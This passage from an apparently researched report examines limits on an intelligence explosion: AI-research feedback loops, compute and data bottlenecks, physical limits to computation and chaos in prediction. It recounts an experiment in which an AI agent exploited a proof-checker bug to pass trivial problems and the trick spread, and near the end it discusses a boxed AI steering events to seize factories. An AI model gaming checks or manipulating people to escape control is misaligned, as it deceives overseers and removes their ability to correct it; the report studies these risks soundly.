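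$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

By then $A$ would be 512 times as high as at the start, and progress would be more than ten times as fast.

This calculation assumes that $r$ stays constant, and the data barely establish that it is above 1 now. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third rules out an $r$ below 1, at which the process would fade. The average $\lambda$ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated effort should keep the figure below two. One possible reason is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers and caused some of the progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make $r$ look too high.

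Other errors could make estimates of $r$ too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat each gain in capability as merely adding more researchers. This understates the effect of a more capable AI if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can.

The time needed to produce each new model is another difficulty. In the calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, developers would have to get at least six doublings from one training run, or improve models without starting from scratch. Both may be possible, but nobody has shown how much progress either would allow.

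Davidson and Tom Houlden made a more cautious forecast in 2025, using a model that included an eventual limit on how far software can improve. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. If they can't replace experiments with thought, a fixed stock of chips will limit their progress. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily thought can replace experiments, and therefore how serious this limit is. Kording and Marinescu applied the same measure to the whole economy.

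Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, the two were good substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. In their alternative model, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that more researchers without more computing power would achieve almost nothing. They warn that they had to construct their measures of computing power and wages from limited data.

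So the same companies' history supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments show what will work at full size. They often do, and developers already use trends from small models to predict how large ones will perform. But the transformer design improves large systems much more than small ones, where its gains are fairly small, so small tests could have understated its value. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also increase the effective size of the leading systems, so the experiments have to get larger too.

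A shortage of chips matters less if AI also helps to produce chips. Davidson and his co-authors found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Each round of this process would take much longer than a round of software improvement alone, because it would depend on factories to produce the chips.

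### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that proponents of an intelligence explosion have given far too little evidence for it. Sustained, accelerating growth is rare, so he thinks anyone who predicts it carries a heavy burden of proof. He adds that ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and that energy and the size of atoms limit computers. Finally, he argues that capability has risen slowly compared with computing power. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings.

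The models already account for some of these objections. The parameter $\beta$ represents the growing difficulty of research, and Whitfill and Wu's elasticity measures one possible bottleneck. Thorstad and the modellers therefore disagree partly about the values of these parameters, which are too uncertain to settle the argument.

His point about slow gains depends on the scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Ord shows that if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, its logarithm does too. But exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, and Ord expects an explosion to be exponential for part of its course. Whether that phase would count as explosive depends on what each further step lets the system do, which the growth equation doesn't measure.

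Thorstad's case is much stronger against growth that accelerates for a long time than against a short burst. Even if a process eventually ran into every obstacle he names, it could first make several years' worth of progress in one year.

### Data, power and evaluation

The models mostly leave out data. Chan and colleagues report an estimate that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, a limit known as the "data wall". AI can generate more text, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving and can get worse.

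The main way around a shortage of training data is to train a model on output better than what it would produce at first. AlphaZero used search to find better moves than its network suggested, then trained the network on them. A language model can similarly spend more time on a problem, keep the answers that pass a check, and learn from those. Models can also practice in simulated worlds. Genewein and colleagues think limited data may slow progress without stopping it. That seems right for mathematics and code, but less certain for biology, where checking an answer may require an experiment.

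Power, chips, money and building sites could also run short. If spending on chips kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would rise almost 10,000-fold in a decade. Even from a base of $100 billion, that would be several times the world's economic output, so this source of growth must slow. Many chips can also sit idle while data moves between thousands of them. The DeepMind report lists income from selling AI, more efficient systems and large-scale construction as things that could help.

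Efficiency gains might help the most. By the report's cautious estimate, better chips and algorithms divide the computing cost of a given job by at least four each year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

Evaluation may be the hardest problem. A system can't reliably improve itself without a way to tell whether a change made it better. Existing tests soon stop distinguishing between the best systems, and people may be unable to judge the work of AI that surpasses them. A system under strong pressure to score well will also find mistakes in the test. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents reported the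 cheating and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to create new tests, including contests in which systems try to beat each other. But as with KataGo, systems that practise against each other may share blind spots that none of them finds. Genewein and colleagues also suggest judging AI by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, although the results would arrive slowly. Without good evaluation, self-improvement could produce systems that score ever higher without becoming more capable.

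### Measurements from 2026

Until recently these arguments were almost entirely theoretical. AI companies now publish some figures about how they use AI in their own research, though outsiders can't check most of them.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research that Claude leads | About 1% in early 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported, with Anthropic's own models doing the rating |
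| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Self-reported |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 | Self-reported |
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |

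Claude "leads" a piece of work when it does the work itself under only high-level human supervision. The share of work Claude leads rose very quickly, but Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. These findings are compatible because, by Amdahl's law, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast if the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed. The easiest work to hand over may also be the least important. Chan and colleagues note that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

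Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the whole feedback loop. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they put at 1 because both seem to triple each year
- the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index, $x$
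- the points gained for a given proportional rise in efficiency, about 6.5

Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if the product is greater than 1:

$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{so } x > 0.154.$$

For acceleration to be self-sustaining, one more point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from the speed-ups that AI engineers report, that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, which is too low, though they think the product has been rising.

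A loop of that strength would still eventually multiply the growth that comes from hiring people and buying chips by $1/(1 - 0.6)$, or 2.5, if all three quantities stayed constant. The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold also depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only triples, the required gain falls to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already be enough. Engineers may also misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's early 2025 study did.

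Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. To show what that could mean, they divide the roughly $10^{13}$ tokens that OpenAI can generate each day by the 500,000 that an AI uses for a day of research:

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^5} = 2 \times 10^7.$$

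That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. It also covers only the researchers' thinking, not whether they would have enough computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

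## Physical calculations of how much computation is possible

The laws of physics would eventually limit self-improvement, and physicists have calculated the maximum computation any computer could do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. Present machines are many orders of magnitude below these limits. How much capability a given amount of computation can produce is a separate problem.

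### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the number of possible states to fall overall, so the surroundings have to gain some, in the form of random molecular motion. The least heat this takes is

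$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule can erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits. Physicists measured this heat in 2012, and in 2016 another team switched a magnetic bit with only 44% more energy than the minimum. Refrigerating a computer doesn't get round the limit, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cold saves.

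Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information. For example, an AND gate destroys information because it takes in two bits and puts out one, which isn't always enough to work out the inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation in steps that it can run backwards. Such a "reversible" computer could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum. Engineers have built circuits of this kind that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but today's AI doesn't run on them.

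### Limits on speed, memory and distance

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's equivalence of mass and energy with the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, and calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most

$$\frac{c^2}{h} \approx 1.36 \times 10^{50} \text{ bits per second,}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $h$ is Planck's constant. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running at this limit, could try every 256-bit encryption key in about two minutes. For 512-bit keys it would need about $10^{72}$ years, so even this much computing power is no match for a problem that grows exponentially.

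Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2} \text{ bits,}$$

where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, that is about $10^{42}$ bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound.

Finally, no signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. The larger a computer is, the longer signals take to travel between its parts.

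### Lloyd's "ultimate laptop"

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer. A system with average energy $E$ can take at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ distinguishable steps per second. If all the computer's mass counts as energy, this gives $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. A few physicists have since argued that a quantum computer could avoid this energy limit on speed.

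Lloyd estimated that the laptop could store about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits, based on the number of possible states of a kilogram of energy in a litre. This is far below Bekenstein's bound, so heat and volume limit the laptop's memory to much less than gravity would allow.

Nobody could use such a machine. Its matter would have to turn entirely into energy, and its memory would be at nearly 600 million kelvins, like the inside of a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, about the power of the Sun. Light would take a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop, during which each bit could change billions of times, so most of the work would have to happen in parallel.

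Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could do about $10^{40}$ operations a second per kilogram. Reading even $10^{23}$ bits of its memory one at a time, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years. He stresses that even ingenious engineers may never reach these limits.

The physicist Dan Roberts calculates in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that a cluster of AI servers would collapse into a black hole if it grew to roughly $10^{37}$ servers. That many servers would weigh as much as several hundred million Suns, so this limit has no practical effect. Roberts concludes that physics rules out an AI with unlimited power but hardly restricts AI as a transformative technology.

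### A brain and an AI chip

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much computation it does. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications.

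Carlsmith's preferred method estimates how much computation it would take to model what the brain's parts do. A brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second. If modelling the effect of a spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. A second method starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. A fourth, which Carlsmith examined only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's parts exchange.

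He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%. These figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

Nvidia announced its Rubin chip in January 2026 with a top speed of $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second. It reportedly draws around 2,000 watts.

| | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule |
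|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | $10^{13}$ | 20 W | $5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Brain, middle estimate | $10^{15}$ | 20 W | $5 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Brain, high estimate | $10^{17}$ | 20 W | $5 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Rubin chip | $5 \times 10^{16}$ | about 2,000 W | $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ |

On the middle estimate, the chip does as much computation as 50 brains and is about half as efficient as a brain. This comparison favors the chip, because Nvidia's figure is for four-bit numbers and the chip is slower with more precise ones.

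The chip also has far less memory than a brain. If each of $10^{14}$ synapses stores about five bits, a brain holds some 60,000 gigabytes, while a Rubin chip has 288, so storing a brain's connections would take over 200 chips. According to Open Philanthropy's report, memory and the speed of access to it often matter more than the number of operations. Present hardware is probably still in the brain's range for raw computation, so most of what AI lacks must come from something other than more raw computation.

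### Forethought's estimate of what remains

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated how much effective compute could still grow through better software, better chips and more chips. They ignored regulation and other human constraints, and they call the result a rough research note.

**Software.** They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is about $10^{15}$ a second for 30 years. They assumed that training GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software would be

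$$\frac{10^{29}}{10^{24}} = 10^5$$

times less efficient than the brain at learning. Brains aren't perfect learners either. People spend little of their time on focused study, the material could be better, and evolution had to work with living cells. Davidson put the possible gain from these sources at another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, which makes 9 to 17 in all, with a midpoint of 13.

**Chips.** Epoch AI estimated that chips of the present type could become about 200 times more efficient, or roughly two orders of magnitude. A different technology might approach Landauer's limit. The note assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, so the most that a joule could buy is

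$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20}}{10} = 3 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Chips managed about $10^{13}$ per joule in early 2025, which leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing might allow more.

**Production.** AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and its share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by about 3,000. Together, these increases could give AI 300,000 times as much power. Collecting the Sun's whole output from space would multiply that by another billion.

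| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 19 |
| Production with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| Production with the Sun's whole output | 9 | 33 |

For scale, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about four orders of magnitude of training computation.

The software figure is the largest but also the weakest. No physical law sets it, and the ends of its range differ by a factor of 100 million. It also depends on two uncertain inputs. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies that a lifetime of learning could take anywhere from $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP. The other input, the figure for GPT-6, was an extrapolation and probably too high. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and according to Genewein and colleagues, the computation in the largest training runs has grown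 about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model released in September 2026 would have used about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and the first step would shrink from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.5.

The chip estimate's assumption that an operation erases only 10 bits is doubtful, because conventional circuits use hundreds of gates to multiply two 8-bit numbers, and many of those gates discard information. The energy figures are much more certain, because the Sun's brightness is not in dispute, but they describe extremes. Using 3,000 times as much energy as today would require collecting more than half of the sunlight that reaches the land and sea, leaving little for farms or forests.

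Even the highest total is far below Lloyd's limits. Chips that performed $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per joule, powered by the Sun's entire output, would do about $10^{46}$ operations a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would do tens of thousands of times more.

### Thinking 10,000 times faster

More computation can mean more minds or faster ones. Yudkowsky and Soares give a figure of 10,000 times human speed, which allows for a thousand transistor switches in series for each neural spike.

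The If Anyone Builds It site argues that a thousand transistor changes in a row is a generous estimate for one neural spike. In the simplest model of a brain, each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits could work out the next state almost at once. Real spikes vary in strength, so the estimate assumes hundreds of transistors that record the strength of one spike and change a thousand times in a row, each change depending on the last. Only the length of this chain affects the speed, because transistors that work side by side add no delay.

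Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if the part they leave out, a neuron's "decision" to fire, took well over a thousand steps in series, since brains do most things in parallel. This is a guess, but even with 10,000 steps per spike, the machine would still be 1,000 times faster than a person. The firing rate matters just as much. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who runs a market for renting AI chips, puts the upper limit at about 1,000 spikes a second, not 100. That change alone would also reduce the advantage to 1,000 times.

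A faster mind needs more power as well as faster switches. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, running a mind at 10,000 times human speed takes $10^{19}$ FLOP per second. At $10^{13}$ FLOP per joule, that requires one megawatt, which a data centre can easily supply. His high estimate implies 100 megawatts, which is expensive but possible.

Moving data is harder. A network the size of the brain has about $10^{15}$ bits of connection strengths, and a conventional chip would have to fetch them all from memory at every step. Cannell calculates that this would take almost 3,000 joules a step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. At 10,000 times that speed it would take three gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. A very fast mind would therefore need to keep its memory right next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, as a brain does, or use only a small part of its network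 at each step.

Physics therefore plausibly allows the figure of 10,000, but chips like today's are much less likely to reach it. Companies also have a reason to prefer running many slower copies of a model, because one fetch from memory can serve many conversations at once. Amodei's expectation of 10 to 100 times human speed could be met with much less capable hardware.

### Cannell's case for the efficient brain

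Cannell argues that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. If he is right, and the brain is already near the limit for conventional computing, hardware has little room to improve once AI matches people.

He starts from the fact that brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which loses some energy as it passes a bit to the next. He argues that Landauer's minimum is too low for this calculation because it applies only to a switch that takes forever or is wrong half the time. A reliable switch needs up to one electronvolt, about 55 times as much. On these assumptions, the brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for its signals and about the same for its synapses. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

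A machine with the brain's design and efficiency would need power in proportion to its speed. Cannell estimates that it would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times. With a fixed supply of power, a designer must choose between a large memory that runs slowly and a small one that runs fast. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for a mind that learns, because such a mind has to store a lifetime of experience. He also thought that the AI chips of 2021 were only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. This agrees with Epoch's estimate for present technology but is far below the six orders of magnitude in Forethought's total.

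Physicists and engineers attacked the wiring argument in an online contest, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes. Steven Byrnes objected that a short wire isn't a row of separate bits, since the voltage rises along its whole length at almost the same time. Another contestant worked out an example with a 100-metre coaxial cable. A one-watt signal loses 0.906 watts on the way, and the cable can carry 160 billion bits a second, so each bit costs

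$$\frac{0.906}{1.6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^5} \approx 6 \times 10^{-17} \text{ joules per millimetre.}$$

That is less than a hundredth of Cannell's supposed minimum. A thick cable would not fit on a chip, and real chip wires do use about as much energy as he says, but the example suggests that they do so because of engineering constraints rather than a law of physics. The organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical" of it but still thought the trade-offs between speed, memory and power were important.

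Even if Cannell is right about the brain, his argument puts only a loose limit on AI, because a computer, unlike a brain, can fill a building and have its own power station. At $10^{13}$ FLOP per joule, a gigawatt would supply as much computation as ten million brains on Carlsmith's middle estimate. By Cannell's figures, a brain-like machine a million times faster than a person would need a hundredth of that power, although keeping it cool would be very difficult.

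His essay also deliberately leaves out how good the brain's learned methods are. A person may need several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which a cheap processor does in a few billionths of a second. The brain can use its parts wastefully even if the parts themselves are close to the limit of efficiency. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* commented that if people discover brain-like algorithms only after they have plenty of hardware, it hardly matters how much further the hardware can improve.

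Cannell accepts that AI can surpass people. His argument is strongest against a sudden, enormous gain from existing resources. If matching one person takes 10 kilowatts, matching ten billion takes 100 trillion watts, about five times what the world now uses. Nobody could build such a power supply quickly, though better software or much better chips could reduce the power needed.

### Delay over distance

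Signal delays make it hard for a large machine to think very fast. A nerve signal crosses the brain in about a thousandth of a second. In a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster, the equivalent signal would have a tenth of a microsecond to cross, and in that time a signal in a wire travels only about 15 metres. Chips drawing a megawatt would fit into a space that size, but a whole data centre would not.

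Light takes 0.133 seconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's circumference. To a mind 10,000 times faster than ours, this would seem like

$$0.133 \times 10^4 \approx 1{,}330 \text{ seconds,}$$

or about 22 minutes. In optical fibre, where light is slower, it would be about 33 minutes. A mind that ran at human speed could spread over the whole planet with hardly any noticeable delay, but a fast one would have to stay small or divide into parts that mostly work alone.

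The delays are far longer for a system that uses the Sun's whole output. Light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, which a fast mind would experience as almost four months. Collectors and computers spread over that distance would work less like one mind than like separate groups exchanging slow messages. Forethought's total of 33 orders of magnitude therefore describes how much computing could exist in the solar system, and no single train of thought could use it all. Most of that growth would go towards what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

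### From computation to capability

None of these calculations shows how capable AI systems could become. Genewein and colleagues say the relationship between computation and capability is hard to determine. If computation keeps growing exponentially, they think capability could grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. They also say that using more computing power for brute-force search achieves little outside toy problems, and that most progress has come from finding better ways to search.

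The "scaling laws" that researchers have found mainly relate computation to how well a model predicts text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the prediction error by about 11%. Nobody can infer from this figure what a model will be able to do. The error also can't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

The effect of more computation varies enormously from task to task. The table applies Forethought's 13 orders of magnitude for software to two kinds of search and to two results from earlier sections, the experiments with the board game Hex and the 2025 study of political persuasion.

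| Task | Effect of more computation | Effect of $10^{13}$ times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search in chess | One more move by one side for about 35 times as much | About 8 more moves ahead |
| Brute-force search in 3-SAT | One more switch for twice as much | 43 more switches |
| Hex | Odds of winning double with each doubling | Odds $10^{13}$ times better, unless play becomes perfect first |
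| Political persuasion | 1.6 percentage points for ten times as much in training | About 21 percentage points |

The first two rows follow from arithmetic, but the last two extrapolate a trend far beyond the range in which researchers measured it. A better method could change any of the four. Nobody has measured a rate for running a company or a scientific research programme, tasks that a superintelligence would have to do better than thousands of experts.

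## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Extra computing power can't make up for missing information about the present. Usually this matters little, because a small measurement error leads to a small prediction error. In a chaotic system, however, small errors grow until the prediction is worthless. Chaos is different from randomness. A chaotic system may follow exact rules, so that two copies starting in exactly the same state would behave alike forever, but nobody can measure a starting state exactly.

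### How fast errors grow

While an error in a chaotic system is still small, it grows roughly exponentially:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the initial error, $t$ is time, and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. If a prediction stops being useful once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, it is useful for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

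The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurement precision. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the horizon by ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by twenty.

### The pinball calculation

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball machine. Three discs with a radius $R$ of 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps $L$ of 5 cm between them. The ball bounces among them without friction, and the aim is to keep it there as long as possible.

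Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $d_0$ apart. They hit the first disc at slightly different points on its curved surface, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. In a head-on collision, the angle between their new paths is $2d_0/R$. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are $2L/R$ times as far apart as before, and glancing collisions separate them even more. After $N$ bounces the distance between them is therefore

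$$d_N \ge \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d_0 = 5^N d_0.$$

An atom is about $10^{-10}$ metres across. After 12 bounces, an error of that size grows to $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ metres, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the middle of a disc that the other missed completely.

| Initial error | About the size of | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
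| $10^{-4}$ m | A hair's width | 3.3 |
| $10^{-7}$ m | A virus | 7.6 |
| $10^{-10}$ m | An atom | 11.9 |
| $10^{-17}$ m | The quantum limit for an 80-gram ball | 21.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only about four bounces, since $\ln 1000 / \ln 5 \approx 4.3$.

The last row corrects a mistake in Heninger's argument. For something as heavy as a pinball, the uncertainty principle allows an error in position about ten million times smaller than the width of an atom, which Heninger thinks is the limit. An atom's width is still a reasonable practical limit, because the surfaces of the ball and discs are made of jostling atoms. Even at the quantum limit, only ten more bounces could be predicted.

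*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes from calculations like this one that some abilities have ceilings that no amount of intelligence can raise. A task can leave little room to outperform people because it is as easy as noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nothing could do it well. The paper argues that predicting a chaotic system beyond its horizon is too hard for anything to do well.

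### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied real example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional limit of about two weeks on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a stricter limit than the one in pinball. Small eddies in the air change faster than large ones, so the smallest errors grow fastest. In a standard theory of turbulence, an error needs only about 0.63 times as long to spread through eddies of half the size. If the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes a time $\tau$, then even an infinitely small error spoils the whole forecast within

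$$\tau\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{\tau}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,\tau.$$

With a $\tau$ of five days, that is 13.5 days. In pinball, better measurement always lets us predict a little further ahead, but here it eventually stops helping. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out important atmospheric processes. More realistic simulations give somewhat longer limits, about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

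### Month-long forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim that the true limit is much further out. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere.

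The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days. In a smaller set of 61 cases, adjusted to fit a longer period, forecasts of large-scale weather patterns remained useful for 27.5 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method requires data on the later weather. But if a slightly different starting state leads to a good forecast for a month, the atmosphere may be predictable for that long.

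The adjustments might instead have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. They tested this explanation further in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) by adjusting GraphCast itself and leaving the starting conditions alone. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting conditions. A large reduction in error therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their month-long forecasts reveal a longer natural limit to prediction.

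Machine-learning models also lack the process that is supposed to cause the limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no butterfly effect in such models. The researchers even trained one to work out the weather up to 6.5 days in the past, although errors should grow very quickly when a simulation of the atmosphere runs backwards. They attribute this to training data that leaves out small, fast motions. When they ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, the growth of small errors was much closer to what physics predicts, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2 days instead of 9.3. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four newer models, which generate many possible forecasts at once, also struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

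Results from a model without the butterfly effect are weak evidence that the effect doesn't matter. Vonich and Hakim could reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, where the effect exists, and that small-scale errors may only weakly influence large weather patterns. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the match came from overfitting, which nobody knows yet. Even if the limit is a month, predicting the weather on a particular day next year would still be impossible.

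### Avoiding chaos and correcting course

Heninger calculated a limit on how many bounces a player can predict, but this does not limit the player's score. As Heninger himself explains, good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it safely, so it spends little time among the discs. A reader commenting on the pinball post quotes Gwern Branwen as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by tiredness.

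Avoiding chaos works only if some predictable route leads to the goal, and an opponent may close that route. For example, a company can stay out of an unstable market, but a country under attack can't avoid a war just because its course is hard to predict.

When chaos is unavoidable, an agent can correct its course instead of predicting far ahead. If it measures the system with an error $\varepsilon$ and corrects it every $\tau$, the error stays near or below $\varepsilon e^{\lambda\tau}$. Someone who could nudge the pinball after every bounce, with an error of a tenth of a millimetre, would keep it within about half a millimetre of the intended path indefinitely. Engineers similarly use fast magnetic controls to hold the unstable plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Chaos can also help the controller, because a small push has a large effect later.

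According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), controlling a chaotic system requires acting faster than errors grow and making corrections that can cancel whatever disturbs the system. Controlling the weather, for example, would mean adjusting the inputs every day. Course correction therefore avoids a limit on intelligence but requires sensors, machinery and continued access, which depend on the controller's power rather than its intelligence. A controller that loses access also loses control, and other people may be pushing the system in another direction.

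Chaos rules out one kind of plan that appears in stories about superintelligence, in which the AI has to foresee every link in a long chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes an AI locked in a box that says something to slightly change a person's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of factories. An AI that could watch events and intervene along the way wouldn't need to predict every step in advance.

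### Averages and rivals

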